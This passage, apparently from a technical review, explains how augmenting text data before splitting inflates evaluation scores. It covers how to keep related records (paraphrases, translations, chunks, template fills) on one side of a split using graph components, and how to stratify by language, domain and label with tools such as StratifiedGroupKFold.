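In the same study, SMOTE lowered macro-F1 for six of the eight classifiers when it was applied correctly, inside the training folds. The neural network behind the 99.7% figure scored 0.803 without SMOTE and 0.702 with it. A leaky evaluation can therefore make an augmentation method look helpful when it makes the model worse.

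### What separates large effects from small ones

Two datasets with many linked records showed much smaller effects. Sadab and Sakhawat (2026), in *Two Emojis of Difference*, studied a benchmark in which eight language models each summarised the same sentences in one to five emojis. Splitting the data by row, so that summaries of one sentence could appear in both the training and test sets, raised macro-F1 by 3.1 points compared with a grouped split. In the purchase records that Gupta studied, repeated items raised accuracy by 0.8 to 8.6 points across all 24 comparisons for models that learned from the words.

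Several differences between the studies probably matter:

- **The model.** This is the best-supported factor, because Hammad and Rababah varied it on the same posts and found anything from 3 to 29 points. Their results fit the earlier finding that models able to fit individual records gain most.
- **How well a variant identifies its source.** With eight summaries per sentence, almost every test record in the emoji benchmark would have had a relative in training under an 80/20 row-level split. But many unrelated sentences must share the same few emojis, so recognising a familiar emoji string reveals little about the label. An exact copy of a 256-word chunk identifies its source completely.
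- **The number of variants.** Dozens of copies give a model much more reason to fit a record than a single copy does. Oversampling produces the most copies in the rarest classes.
- **Room to improve.** The honest scores for preterm birth and depression were close to guessing, so there was a lot of room for inflation.

The effect of dataset size is harder to judge. The 2015 experiments on resampling before cross-validation found very little bias in very large datasets, and the preterm and depression datasets are both tiny. Yet the Reddit task had about 27,700 posts in its five-class version, and the six-class version still showed 29 points of inflation for XGBoost. A large dataset can contain very small classes, however. Only about 335 of those 27,700 posts were about schizophrenia, and the leaky procedure would have copied them many times.

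None of these studies varied the number of variants, their closeness and the dataset size separately, so their results cannot show which of the three matters most.

### When more than the leak changes

A drop in the score after someone corrects a split can have causes other than leakage. *Which data subset should be augmented for deep learning?* (2023) describes an example, a study of breast-cancer images by Zeng and Zhang. They tripled 60,000 cancer-positive image patches by rotation, then divided all the patches into training, validation and test sets. They had also set aside unrotated patches from 30 other patients.

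The model had an F1 of 86.4% on the leaky test set and 77.1% on the patients set aside, but the difference in class mix alone could explain nearly all of this drop. Balanced accuracy, the average of the recall on the two classes, fell only from 85.3% to 84.6%. Tripling the positive patches had raised the proportion of positives in the leaky test set. A model with 85% recall on both classes gets an F1 of 0.85 when half of the patches are positive, and 0.76 when 28% are, as in the original dataset.

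Changing the set of classes can also shift scores by several points. Hammad and Rababah ran their corrected procedure again without the general mental-illness forum, which was hard to tell from the others. XGBoost then scored between 0.735 and 0.762, depending on how they selected the text, compared with 0.670 on all six classes. Comparing the leaky six-class score with a corrected five-class score would therefore underestimate the inflation.

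Zeng and Zhang's design has one advantage over most of the others because they scored the same fitted model on both test sets. Researchers who want to measure inflation could build on this by setting aside some untouched source texts, running the leaky procedure on the rest, and scoring the resulting model on both its own test set and the untouched texts. They would also need to give the two test sets the same class mix or use a measure that does not depend on it.

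### Paraphrases and back-translation

No published study seems to have paraphrased or back-translated a text dataset, split it both by row and by lineage group, and compared the scores. The results for copies, chunks and blends cannot substitute for that comparison, because a paraphrase can differ much more from its source than any of these do.

The closest evidence on edited variants comes from computer code. In *Assessing Data Augmentation-Induced Bias in Training and Testing of Machine Learning Models*, More and Bradbury (2025) found that F1 averaged 8 points higher on edited versions of training items than on new items, although it was lower in one of the five categories. Boulila and colleagues found that 50.2% of test records in a random split of augmented Reddit posts were linked to training records, but this share does not measure how much the score rose.

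The table collects the measured cases. Differences are in percentage points, and the last column lists other changes that could have affected the comparison.

| Study and data | Leak | With leak | Corrected | Difference | Other changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vandewiele and colleagues, random numbers | SMOTE | AUC 0.95 | 0.48 | 47 | Synthetic test records |
| Vandewiele and colleagues, six preterm-birth studies | SMOTE and a variant of it | AUC 0.96–0.99 | 0.47–0.62 | 36–49 | Synthetic test records |
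| Hammad and Rababah, Reddit posts | Chunks and copies | Macro-F1 0.686–0.960 | 0.633–0.670 | 3–29 | Class mix, possibly text selection |
| Hamza-Cherif and Settouti, interviews | MixUp | Macro-F1 0.79–0.82 | 0.47–0.52 | 27–33 | Training size, validation set |
| Zeng and Zhang, breast-cancer images | Rotated copies | F1 0.864 | 0.771 | 9 | Class mix, patients |
| Gupta, purchase records | Repeated items | Accuracy, varies by model | Varies by model | 1–9 | Difficulty of test set |
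| Sadab and Sakhawat, emoji summaries | Eight summaries per sentence | Macro-F1 | Macro-F1 | 3 | None known |
| Somón Sánchez and Gutiérrez-Naranjo, migraine | SMOTE | Accuracy up to 99.7% | Macro-F1 up to 0.803 | Not comparable | Measure |

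## Which records must stay on the same side of the split?

A group split keeps related records on the same side, and which records count as related depends on what the score is supposed to show. If it should show that a model works on new posts, all versions of a post must stay on the same side. If it should show that the model works on new users, all of a user's posts must stay on the same side, which is a stricter requirement.

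The right split depends on the task, and a stricter one is not always better. *CHiPS* (2026) describes a method that identifies who wrote Romanian texts. It keeps each work on one side of the split but allows different works by the same author on both sides. Keeping all of an author's works on one side would have made the test impossible, because a model can't name an author it has never seen. *Fifty-Two Shades of Pig* (2026), an audit of 128 time-series datasets, draws the same distinction. Predicting a property of new people requires a split by person, while recognising a known person requires new recordings of that person. The audit found that 24 of the datasets had a split that broke the rule for their task.

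### Common kinds of related records

| Related records | Unit to keep whole |
|---|---|
| Paraphrases and word-level edits | Source text |
| Translations | Source text, across all languages |
| Chunks of one document | Document |
| Prompts filled from one template | Template, filler or both |
| Several models' answers to one question | Question |

Paraphrases are the simplest case. In *Not Safe for All*, Kim, Choi and Kim (2026) tested whether the filters that screen image-generation prompts treat dialects of English fairly. They had a language model rewrite 4,616 standard prompts in five dialects, then retrained one filter on a 9:1 split that kept each prompt and its five paraphrases on the same side. With six versions of every prompt, a row-level split at that ratio would have put another version of practically every test prompt in the training set. They found no base prompt or exact text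 on both sides, and the most similar pair of standard prompts across the split had a Jaccard similarity of 0.68 (the share of their short word sequences found in both). They compared only wording, so two differently worded prompts for the same scene could still be on opposite sides.

When a model is trained to produce text, augmenting before the split can put test answers in the training set. *Small Is Enough* (Chakravorty, 2026) trained small models to rewrite AI-edited text in one user's style. Three helper models each paraphrased 487 paragraphs from the user's scientific papers, giving 1,461 pairs of a paraphrase and the original that the model should restore. Holding out 15% of the pairs at random would have left the exact answers to about 98% of test items in the training set. Chakravorty instead split by paragraph, with 414 for training and 73 for evaluation. But the paragraphs come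 from only about 36 papers, and paragraphs from the same paper share a subject and terminology. Splitting by paper would better test how well the model helps the user with new papers.

All chunks of a document must stay on the same side of the split, so documents must be split into training and test sets before they are cut into chunks. Hammad and Rababah's corrected procedure for Reddit posts follows this order. *CHiPS* does too, and it also puts all files of a multi-part work in one group.

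Filled templates are harder to split because each combines a frame with a filler. "Where can I buy a lamp in Lyon?" shares its frame with other prompts from the same template, and its filler with prompts about lamps or Lyon from other templates. The first version of the corpus in *KinyaMed* (2026) held out whole families of templates, and no family or complete text appeared on both sides of the split. Yet all 114,321 evaluation rows contained a phrase that also occurred in training and indicated the label. The corpus's manifest listed this overlap from the first commit, but nobody read that field. The developer has to hold out at least the part of the prompt that indicates the label.

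Datasets of model outputs often contain many answers to the same question. In *Do Encoders Suffice?*, Jeon, Medler and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to judge whether a chatbot's response to a hostile prompt was harmful. They ran 9,968 prompts through up to 16 models, with several attack techniques and settings, which produced 563,216 records. A classifier trained on a row-level split could learn which questions tend to draw harmful answers and make little use of the responses. They therefore kept all records with the same question text together, whichever model or technique produced them, and balanced the folds by label. This rule still treats reworded versions of a question as different questions, and the data may well contain some, since some of the 14 source datasets overlap.

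Related outputs are much easier to keep together if the developer records their origin when generating them. In *SHELF* (2026), a benchmark for classifying library documents, several models write from the same specification of subject, genre, audience and length. Each document carries an identifier computed from its specification, so documents written from the same specification share an identifier. An older part of the corpus was split by document because it has no stored specifications, so only the newer part is protected against this leakage.

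### Finding the groups

Records can be related in more than one way, and relations form chains. A paraphrase of a translation of a post is related to the post, even if the paraphrase's entry names only the translation. The standard solution treats the dataset as a graph:

1. Make every record a node, including source texts that are no longer in the dataset.
2. Link two records if one derives from the other or if they share a source, such as a document or a question.
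3. Find the connected components. Within a component, a path of links joins any two records, and no link leads out of it.
4. Assign each component whole to training, validation or test.

Software can do the third step by starting with each record in its own set and merging two sets whenever a link joins them. *Refnd* (Lavertu, Côté and colleagues, 2026) formally states the guarantee for biochemical data: if the final sets, called components, correctly recover the underlying families, every test record comes from a family absent from training.

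Suppose a developer has an English file and a Spanish file of customer comments, each with its own source column.

| Record | Text | Source in the file |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The delivery came late and the box had a hole in it. | None |
| 2 | My parcel turned up behind schedule, with damaged packaging. | 1 |
| 3 | La entrega llegó tarde y la caja tenía un agujero. | None |
| 4 | El paquete vino con retraso y en una caja rota. | 3 |
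| 5 | The driver was early and very friendly. | None |
| 6 | Friendly driver, arrived ahead of time. | 5 |

The source columns link records 1–2, 3–4 and 5–6, and an old translation log shows that record 3 is a translation of record 1. Together, these links form two groups, {1, 2, 3, 4} and {5, 6}. Records 2 and 4 must therefore stay on the same side of the split, although they are in different languages and neither is a direct translation of the other. From the source columns alone, there would seem to be three groups, and a group split could train on records 1 and 2 and test on records 3 and 4.

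If the developer had deleted record 1 during cleaning and built the graph afterwards, record 2 would have lost its connection to the Spanish records. Deleted sources should therefore stay in the graph as nodes.

*Building a Dataset for Music Sample Identification* (2026) reports the same problem with missing data. Each record in the dataset links two recordings, one of which samples the other. A random 80/10/10 split of these links put 54% of the test recordings in the training or validation set too. Splitting by component removed the overlap, but missing metadata or audio can still break a true component into pieces that look unrelated. Datasets of text pairs, such as questions and answers, can leak in the same way when one question or answer belongs to several pairs.

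Identifiers can also be wrong. In *Beyond Solver Verdicts* (2026), no problem identifier appeared in both the training data and the benchmark, but 298 of the 950 benchmark rows (31.4%) had exactly the same problem text as a training row, because two rounds of data construction had given the same problems new identifiers. The overlap made little difference to the detection score, which was 0.961 on all rows and 0.955 on the rows with new problem text. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which describes a corpus of old Polish texts, found newspaper issues that a library had catalogued twice and a book that two libraries had scanned. Some of these copies were on opposite sides of a document-level split.

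Records should also stay on the same side of the split as the dataset grows. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* recommends assigning each unit with a stable hash, a fixed function that turns the unit's identifier into a number that determines its side. With a shuffle, adding records can silently change the assignment of the old ones, even if the random seed is fixed. A hash does not help when a newly discovered link joins a training component to a test component. The simplest repair is then to move the test component into training and score the model again on the remaining test records. *Wieszcz-XIX* did this with 180 documents.

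### Parallel articles in different languages

Translations need special care because a check for shared wording will miss most of them. Bhattacharjee, Hasan and colleagues (2021) built *CrossSum*, a dataset for summarising an article in a different language. They took BBC News articles in 45 languages and paired each with the summary of a matching article in another language. At first they kept the source collection's split into training and test sets, so versions of one story in different languages could fall on different sides.

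They then trained a model to write summaries in a single target language from articles in any language. They scored it with ROUGE-2, which measures the overlap in two-word sequences between generated and reference summaries on a scale of 0 to 100. The scores were around 40 for many language pairs and as high as 60 for some, while earlier work on multilingual summarisation had reported 10 to 20.

Many of the model's summaries were identical to the references. This can happen when the test set has the Japanese version of a story and the training set has the Bengali version, both with the same English summary. The model only has to recognise that the two articles tell the same story to repeat the summary it memorised. Bhattacharjee and colleagues called this "implicit leakage". They noted that matching stories across languages is a strength of the model, but that it makes the benchmark misleading.

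They fixed this using the graph they had already built to match the articles. The graph linked two summaries in different languages if each was the other's nearest neighbour and their LaBSE similarity exceeded 0.7437. LaBSE is a model that represents sentences from many languages as comparable vectors. They assigned each connected component to one part of an 80/10/10 split, and also removed near-identical summaries within each language. The unusually high scores disappeared, and they found no more exact copies in the outputs.

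The earlier scores of 10 to 20 come from a different task, so the gap between them and 40 doesn't measure inflation. The copied summaries are much stronger evidence than this gap. The repair also depends on the quality of the links. Annotators accepted about 96% of a sample of matched summaries, but this check didn't cover matching articles that the method missed, which could still be on opposite sides of the split.

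Three other multilingual datasets from 2020 and 2021 used simpler rules:

- *EXAMS* (2020) contains school exam questions, some of which students could take in several languages. All versions of a question go to the same part, even where this slightly upsets the intended proportions.
- Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2020), in *WikiLingua*, put English how-to articles in the test set if they covered the same topic as a test article in any of four other languages. This left about 69,000 of 141,457 English articles for training and validation.
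- De Bruyn, Lotfi and colleagues (2021), in *MFAQ*, split frequently asked questions by website and allowed only single-language sites into the validation set. Otherwise a travel company's French pages could be in training and its Spanish pages in validation.

Newer datasets often have variation in both wording and language. Albattra, Bahgat and colleagues (2026), in *HerHealthEval*, tested how well models understand questions about women's health in English, French and Arabic. Each case has six forms per language, such as a clinical, a lay and a hedged version, which makes 18 records per case. Three exclusion rules separate these records from the data used for fine-tuning:

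- **Exact match:** no identical wording on both sides.
- **Source provenance:** no records from the same source instance on both sides.
- **Paraphrase family:** no versions of the same underlying concern on both sides, in any language or register.

The rules catch different failures. Text matching can find a question that appears in two collections under different identifiers. Provenance can link a French translation to its English source, which text matching can't do. The family rule also covers questions from different sources that express the same concern, but how many it groups together depends on how broadly one defines a concern. Albattra and colleagues give menstrual irregularity as an example, and a family that broad could include questions from many unrelated patients.

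### When everything merges

Adding more kinds of links makes leakage less likely, but it also makes the components larger. Eventually one component can contain nearly the whole dataset, leaving too few records for the other side of the split.

Grynets, Babenko and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Self-Learning Migration Agent Learn?*, ran into this problem when testing whether an agent that converts Oracle database code to PostgreSQL improved by storing experience from earlier tasks. Each of their 1,833 pairs had an Oracle snippet and a PostgreSQL documentation example that served as the reference answer. There were only 664 different references, so many pairs shared one. Under the original random split, 72% of test pairs had a reference that also occurred in training. The existing leakage tests all passed because they checked only the Oracle snippets and the pair identifiers. A simple program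 that copied the reference of the most similar training snippet scored 0.222 for agreement with the correct reference, while the best language-model system scored 0.163.

Grouping the pairs by both reference and documentation family, a broader category of related material, joined 1,754 of the 1,833 pairs (96%) into one component, because a single shared reference connects two entire families. Grynets and colleagues therefore grouped by reference alone, which gave 664 components, the largest with 51 pairs. With this split, the copying program's score fell to 0.119.

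Some dependence between training and test data remains under this split. Of the 113 documentation families in the new test set, 88 also occur in training. Copying the reference of the most similar training snippet still beats copying a random one, which scores 0.078. The new split therefore tests the agent on unseen references, but mostly on familiar topics, and provides much less evidence about unfamiliar ones. The repair still changed the main conclusion, since stored experience had seemed to help under the original split but showed no clear gain under the new one.

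Test records in the same component are also related to each other. One reference accounted for 42 of the 374 new test pairs and for 88% of the average gain per pair from stored experience. When Grynets and colleagues gave each reference equal weight, the gain fell from 0.029 to 0.005, with an interval that included zero. The number of components is therefore a better guide than the number of records to how much evidence a test set contains.

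In *A Symmetric Layer-Union Audit of Component Collapse in Hierarchical Procedural Corpora*, Zheng and Xu (2026) examined how often merging happens in six collections of instructions and similar texts. They linked passages with nearly the same content, then passages from the same document, then used both kinds of link together. The table shows the share of passages in the largest component.

| Collection | Same content | Same document | Both |
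|---|---|---|---|
| Doc2Dial | 1.3% | 1.6% | 98.8% |
| MyFixit | 0.2% | 0.1% | 41.6% |
| Human Know-How | 0.8% | 0.3% | 13.8% |
| OpenPI | 1.9% | 0.1% | 10.6% |
| X-WLP | 0.5% | 0.9% | 10.4% |
| WIQA | 0.2% | 0.4% | 1.5% |

MyFixit consists of repair guides. If two guides both contain the step "Remove the battery", that step connects every other step in both guides, and a third guide can join through a different shared step. This is a plausible explanation for the large components, but Zheng and Xu could not distinguish it from the simpler possibility that these collections have more links overall. They chose the six collections deliberately, so two collapses out of six does not show how common the problem is.

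A count of components can hide a collapse. Doc2Dial still has 18 components with both kinds of links, but one of them holds almost everything. Zheng and Xu also report an effective number of components, where $p_j$ is the share of records in component $j$:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{\sum_j p_j^2}$$

This is 1.02 for Doc2Dial and 5.8 for MyFixit, although MyFixit has 5,375 components. MyFixit can still be split 80/20 if the largest component goes in training, but it can't be divided into five equal folds for cross-validation. The test set in the 80/20 split would contain no guides from the largest component, so it might be unrepresentative.

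One option is to drop a broad kind of link, as Grynets and colleagues did, which keeps all the data but limits what we can conclude from the score. Another is to cut weak links. Bhattacharjee and colleagues limited components to 50 summaries, because a story should have at most one summary in each of the 45 languages, and larger components probably contained false matches. Cutting makes sense for links based on similarity, which may be wrong, but not for recorded translations or paraphrases.

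A developer can also keep related prompts out of opposite sides of the split by discarding some of them. Suppose 20 templates each take the same 50 phrases, giving 1,000 prompts. Grouping prompts that share a template or a phrase puts all 1,000 in one group, which leaves nothing to split. The developer could instead hold out 4 templates and 10 phrases, test on the 40 prompts that combine them, train on the 640 that use neither, and discard the 320 that mix held-out and training parts.

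Lavertu and colleagues do something similar with protein fragments. They divide a large component into densely linked clusters, assign the clusters, and delete every training record with a direct link to a test record. With augmented text, this rule can miss leakage if each paraphrase is linked only to its source. If one paraphrase is in the test set while its source and another paraphrase are in training, the rule deletes the source but leaves the other paraphrase in training. Linking all members of a lineage group to one another first avoids this.

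Even without a giant component, large units can leave a test set with little variety. *FormStruct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for reading the structure of forms, keeps all forms from the same template on one side of the split. Its 1,100 test forms come from only 11 templates, so each template makes up about 9% of the test set. The share of one subject area differs by 26.5 percentage points between the training and test sets.

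## How do you balance a split by language, domain and label while keeping groups whole?

A split of a multilingual dataset should usually keep related records in the same set and give the training, validation and test sets similar proportions of each language, domain and label. Balancing these proportions is called stratification. The two aims can conflict, because keeping a large group whole may skew the proportions.

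Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, prioritize keeping groups whole and stratify only as far as the groups allow. Keeping groups whole matters more because an uneven split makes the score less precise for some kinds of text, while separating related records can inflate the score for all of them.

Balancing the split doesn't conflict with keeping groups whole if every group contains a single original text and the developer splits before augmenting. Each original can then go wherever it improves the balance, and its variants go with it. Balancing is harder when groups contain several originals, such as human translations of one article or many reviews of one film.

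### Why balancing each attribute separately can leave gaps

Suppose a dataset has 80 source texts in two languages, two domains and two labels. A cell is one combination of these attributes, such as positive Spanish news. There are eight cells, with ten texts each. The developer wants a test set of 20 texts, with ten in each language, ten in each domain and ten with each label. This test set meets all of those targets:

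| Test texts | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| English news | 5 | 0 |
| English reviews | 0 | 5 |
| Spanish news | 0 | 5 |
| Spanish reviews | 5 | 0 |

Half of the cells are empty, so a model could mislabel every positive Spanish news article without lowering its score on this test. Checking pairs of attributes would not reveal the empty cells, because every pair of values has five texts. The five positive Spanish texts, for example, are all reviews.

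The usual solution is to give each record a single code for its cell, such as "es-news-pos", and to stratify on that code.

### How StratifiedGroupKFold works

The function that most Python users reach for, `train_test_split`, can stratify by label but can't account for groups, as the scikit-learn user guide points out. The same library has a class called `StratifiedGroupKFold` that does both. It takes one column of classes and one column of group identifiers, and divides the groups into folds in three steps:

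1. Count each group's records in every class.
2. Sort the groups by the standard deviation of those counts, highest first. This puts large groups concentrated in one or a few classes at the front, while there are still many other groups left to compensate for them.
3. Try the next group in every fold and keep it in the fold that leaves the classes most evenly spread. If several folds are equally good, choose the one with the fewest records.

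The score for trying a group in a fold is

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C} \operatorname{sd}_k\!\left(\frac{n_{ck}}{n_c}\right)$$

where $C$ is the number of classes, $n_c$ is the number of records in class $c$, and $n_{ck}$ is the number that fold $k$ would contain. The standard deviation is taken across folds, and the lowest score wins. Dividing by $n_c$ gives a rare class as much influence as a common one.

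The scikit-learn documentation page for *StratifiedGroupKFold* has an example with 17 records in eight groups. Six records are in class 1 (called positive here) and eleven are in class 0 (negative). The table shows how the algorithm fills three folds, A, B and C.

| Group | Records | Fold | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 negative | C | All folds are empty, so the choice is arbitrary |
| 3 | 3 positive | A | All folds score the same, and A is empty |
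| 1 | 2 negative | B | A and B score the same, and B is empty |
| 2 | 2 positive | B | B and C score the same, and B has fewer records |
| 6 | 2 negative | A | A has no negatives |
| 8 | 2 negative | B | A and B score the same, and B has fewer records |
| 4 | 1 positive | C | C has no positives |
| 7 | 1 negative | A | A has the fewest negatives |

The folds have three, two and one positives, and three, four and four negatives. Two positives in each fold would be more even, but group 3 has three positives and has to stay whole.

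To balance language, domain and label together, the developer passes the cell code as the class. A group can contain several classes, so it can span languages without being assigned to just one. For example, a complaint to customer support and its Spanish translation add one record to "en-support-neg" and one to "es-support-neg", and the algorithm counts both when it places the pair.

The counts include every row, so a source text with 16 variants in the dataset counts 17 times. A developer who wants to balance source texts should split only the originals, then put each variant in the same split as its original.

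### Limits of the algorithm

`StratifiedGroupKFold` is greedy: it never moves a group once it has placed it. The scikit-learn guide warns that it can produce an uneven split even when a perfect one exists. Suppose five groups contain 3, 3, 2, 2 and 2 records of a rare class, and there are two folds. The algorithm puts one group of three in each fold, then adds the groups of two, which leaves 7 records in one fold and 5 in the other. Putting both groups of three in the same fold would have given 6 and 6. The contributor who proposed `StratifiedGroupKFold` to scikit-learn doubted whether it was useful enough to include, but had not found a better method that avoided brute force.

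Very small cells can also leave a language out of the test set, because the algorithm treats "es-news-pos" and "es-news-neg" as unrelated classes. If Spanish has eight cells with two texts each, the score doesn't prevent all 16 texts from landing in folds that become training data. A finer code therefore does less to preserve the overall proportion of each language.

According to the release notes for scikit-learn's *Version 1.8* (2025), earlier versions of the class also had a bug that kept it from preserving stratification when the user turned on shuffling. Anyone who made a shuffled split with one of those versions should recount the cells.

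Stratification can also make results look more certain than they are. It makes the folds more alike, so scores vary less from fold to fold. According to scikit-learn, this variation then no longer reflects the uncertainty about rare classes. Baygin and colleagues give a made-up example in which accuracy has a standard deviation of 5.3 points over 20 unstratified test sets and 1.2 points over 20 rounds of stratified fivefold cross-validation. Much of that difference would probably remain without stratification, because each round of cross-validation scores all 120 records, while each test set has only 18.

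### Turning 20 folds into a 70/15/15 split

`StratifiedGroupKFold` makes folds of roughly equal size. To get a split of about 70/15/15, a developer can make 20 folds and merge 14 for training, 3 for validation and 3 for testing. Each group stays within one fold, so merging folds keeps it whole.

A cell can reach all 20 folds only if it occurs in at least 20 groups. scikit-learn gives a warning when the smallest class has fewer members than there are folds, but it counts rows. A cell with 40 rows from four groups triggers no warning, although it can reach at most four folds.

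A cell that misses some folds can still appear in all three merged parts, depending on which folds the developer merges. Suppose a cell has ten independent sources in ten different folds. Three test folds picked at random would miss all ten sources about one time in ten. There are 775,200 ways to assign 20 folds as 14, 3 and 3, so a computer can try them all and keep the one whose cell counts come closest to the target. Choosing the split this way doesn't bias the score as long as the developer never looks at how a model performs on the candidates.

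### Iterative stratification

The other main family of methods comes from multi-label classification, where one record can have several labels. Sechidis, Tsoumakas and Vlahavas (2011) introduced iterative stratification in *On the Stratification of Multi-Label Data*. It suits this problem because a record's language, domain and label can serve as three tags, such as "Spanish", "news" and "positive".

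The method first calculates how many records with each tag each part should receive. It then takes the tag with the fewest unassigned records and places those records one at a time, each in the part that is furthest below its target for that tag. If parts are tied, it chooses the one that needs the most records overall, and if they are still tied, it chooses at random. It then moves on to the next rarest tag. Tiittanen, Holm and Törönen (2021) explain in *A new approach to multilabel stratified cross validation* that rare tags go first because there are fewer ways to distribute them evenly and a difference of one or two records matters more.

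This balances each tag but not combinations of tags, so it can leave a gap like the one in the eight-cell example. *A Network Perspective on Stratification of Multi-Label Data* (Szymański and Kajdanowicz, 2017) therefore introduced a second-order version that places the rarest pair of tags first. The paper compared the methods on standard multi-label datasets with ten folds. For four of the datasets, the table shows the average percentage of label pairs that had no examples in a fold.

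| Dataset | Plain k-fold | Iterative | Second-order |
|---|---|---|---|
| emotions | 28.5% | 25.1% | 16.1% |
| scene | 71.1% | 31.2% | 27.6% |
| mediamill | 49.1% | 36.4% | 32.4% |
| Corel5k | 82.8% | 70.9% | 69.9% |

The second-order version helped on all four datasets, but by only one point on Corel5k. Some gaps are unavoidable, because a pair with three examples must be missing from at least seven of the ten folds.

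Balancing pairs can leave some cells empty, as the eight-cell example shows. The scikit-multilearn library, documented in *Multi-label data stratification*, lets users choose the order, and third order would cover each combination of language, domain and label. When cells are too small to spread across the parts, balancing pairs may be better because it at least keeps the number of positive Spanish texts in proportion.

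### Methods that search for a good split

A program can also start with a complete split and keep improving it, instead of placing each record once. *EvoSplit* (Florez-Revuelta, 2021) starts with a population of random candidate splits, each a list that assigns every record to a part. It makes new candidates by joining sections of two lists or by reassigning 1% of the records, then moves records at random until every part has exactly the required size. It keeps the candidates whose labels, or pairs of labels, are most evenly distributed, and stops when they no longer improve. The user can also require at least one example of every label in every part, wherever there are enough examples. Applied to cell codes, that option would prevent empty cells.

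Tiittanen and colleagues propose a simpler search called OptiSplit. It starts with a random split, finds the most uneven class, and moves records from folds with too many to folds with too few. It keeps the change only if the total unevenness over all classes falls.

They also found a fault in the measure that researchers commonly use to judge these splits, which compares the odds of a class (records with it divided by records without it) in each fold and in the whole dataset. Suppose a class makes up 1% of the data and is missing from a fold. The difference in odds is about 0.010. If a class that makes up half the data has a share of 49% in the fold, the difference is 0.039. The trivial fault counts almost four times as much as the serious one. Tiittanen and colleagues recommend the relative deviation instead:

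$$\text{relative deviation} = \frac{|d_c - p_{cj}|}{d_c}$$

Here $d_c$ is the share of class $c$ in the dataset and $p_{cj}$ is its share in part $j$. The missing class now scores 1 and the slightly uneven one scores 0.02. On the bibtex dataset with five folds, the average relative deviation was 17% for random splitting, 6% for iterative stratification, 4% for the second-order version and 2% for OptiSplit, which minimises this same measure.

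Most of these methods were not designed for groups:

| Method | What it balances | Keeps groups whole |
|---|---|---|
| `train_test_split` | One class column | No |
| `GroupKFold` | Size of folds | Yes |
| `StratifiedGroupKFold` | One class column | Yes |
| Iterative stratification | Each tag | No |
| Second-order version | Pairs of tags | No |
| EvoSplit | Labels, pairs or both | No |
| OptiSplit | Each class | No |

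A "no" in the last column doesn't matter if each group has one original and the developer passes only the originals to the method. For groups with several originals, a developer could adapt EvoSplit to assign whole groups instead of records. Exact sizes would then usually be impossible, so the adapted version would have to optimise the size of each part instead of fixing it in advance.

*Splytters* (2026) describes a Python library with 31 splitting methods, some with group-aware variants. One method can use linear programming to balance the split by label and group, but its purpose is to make the training and test sets as different as possible. Balancing groups across a split is also different from keeping each group on one side.

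### How many sources each cell needs

A split can only balance combinations of language, domain and label that appear in the data. Suppose a dataset covers three languages (English, Spanish and Arabic), four domains (news, reviews, forums and customer support) and two labels (positive and negative), which makes 24 combinations, or cells. With 20 independent sources in each cell, the dataset has 480 sources, and a 15% test set has 72, or three per cell.

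A purely random test set of 72 would leave at least one cell empty about 60% of the time, so stratification helps. But three sources are too few to estimate accuracy in a cell precisely. The measured accuracy can only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%, and even if the model labels all three correctly, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy on that kind of text runs from 29% to 100%.

The number of test sources needed for a given margin of error $m$ at accuracy $p$ is approximately

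$$n = \frac{1.96^2\, p(1-p)}{m^2}$$

For an accuracy of 80% and a margin of ±5 points, this is $3.84 \times 0.16 / 0.0025 \approx 246$. The table applies this result to a cell with a 15% test share.

| Sources in the cell | Test sources | Margin at 80% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3 | Too few to calculate this way |
| 100 | 15 | 20 points |
| 400 | 60 | 10 points |
| 1,640 | 246 | 5 points |

A margin of 5 points in all 24 cells would take about 39,000 source texts. Few projects have that many, so most can get precise results only for larger categories.

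The 246 sources have to be independent. If the test set contains related records, Baygin and colleagues suggest a standard approximation for the effective sample size:

$$N_{\text{eff}} \approx \frac{N}{1+(\bar m - 1)\rho}$$

Here $N$ is the number of records, $\bar m$ the average number per group, and $\rho$ the correlation between records in the same group. Suppose the 246 test records are 82 articles in three languages each, and the model tends to get all versions of an article right or all wrong. If the correlation is 0.6, the effective sample size is about 112, and the margin is 7.4 points instead of 5. The correlation is rarely known, so Baygin and colleagues recommend treating the number of groups as the sample size.

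A small test set gives only a rough estimate of performance on a rare label. In a dataset of 120 records with 20 positives, a 15% test set has about three positives, so missing one more lowers recall by 33 points.

### What to do about small cells

Before splitting, the developer should set the minimum number of test sources a cell needs for its score to be reported separately. For example, a project might require at least 60, which gives a margin of error of about 10 points. Setting the minimum in advance prevents the developer from reporting a small cell only when its score happens to be good.

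The developer can merge cells below the minimum for the split. If Arabic has few forum posts and few support messages, the two domains can share one code for each label. The original domain stays in the dataset, so the developer can still count how many texts from each domain ended up in the test set. The merged code guarantees only the combined proportion, so all of the Arabic support messages might still go to training.

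A rare cell can also have a larger test share than the others, but the overall score then needs reweighting. Suppose a common cell has 900 sources and a rare cell has 100. The developer tests on 15% of the common cell (135 sources) and half of the rare one (50). If the model gets 108 and 30 right, its accuracy is 80% on the common cell and 60% on the rare one. Pooling the test records gives $138/185 = 74.6\%$, which is too low because the rare cell is overrepresented. Weighting each cell by its share of the dataset gives

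$$0.9 \times 80\% + 0.1 \times 60\% = 78\%$$

The larger test share reduces the margin of error for the rare cell from about 25 points to 14, but it leaves the model 50 rare texts to train on instead of 85, which may make it worse on those texts. If users will send a different mix of texts than the dataset contains, the weights should reflect the users' mix. For F1, the weights should be applied to individual test records before computing precision and recall.

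Cross-validation over groups tests every source, so a cell with 20 sources has 20 test predictions instead of three. The margin of error is still about 18 points.

Collecting more originals is the only remedy that adds new evidence about a cell. When that isn't possible, the developer can report marginal scores (one for each language, domain and label) instead of scores for each cell. In the 24-cell example, each language has 24 test sources, each domain 18 and each label 36, with margins of error of about 16, 18 and 13 points. These are still wide, and marginal scores can mislead when the cells differ in size. If most Spanish texts are easy positive reviews, a high Spanish score may mostly reflect how easy those reviews are to classify.

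### Film reviews from Kazakhstan

Large datasets can still be imbalanced, as *100,000+ Movie Reviews from Kazakhstan* (Yeshpanov, 2026) shows. The corpus contains 100,502 reviews of 4,943 films from a ticketing website, each labelled by language and sentiment. "Mixed" reviews switch between languages, usually Kazakh and Russian.

| Language | Negative | Neutral | Positive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
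| Russian | 26,936 | 4,140 | 65,673 | 96,749 |
| Kazakh | 178 | 127 | 2,334 | 2,639 |
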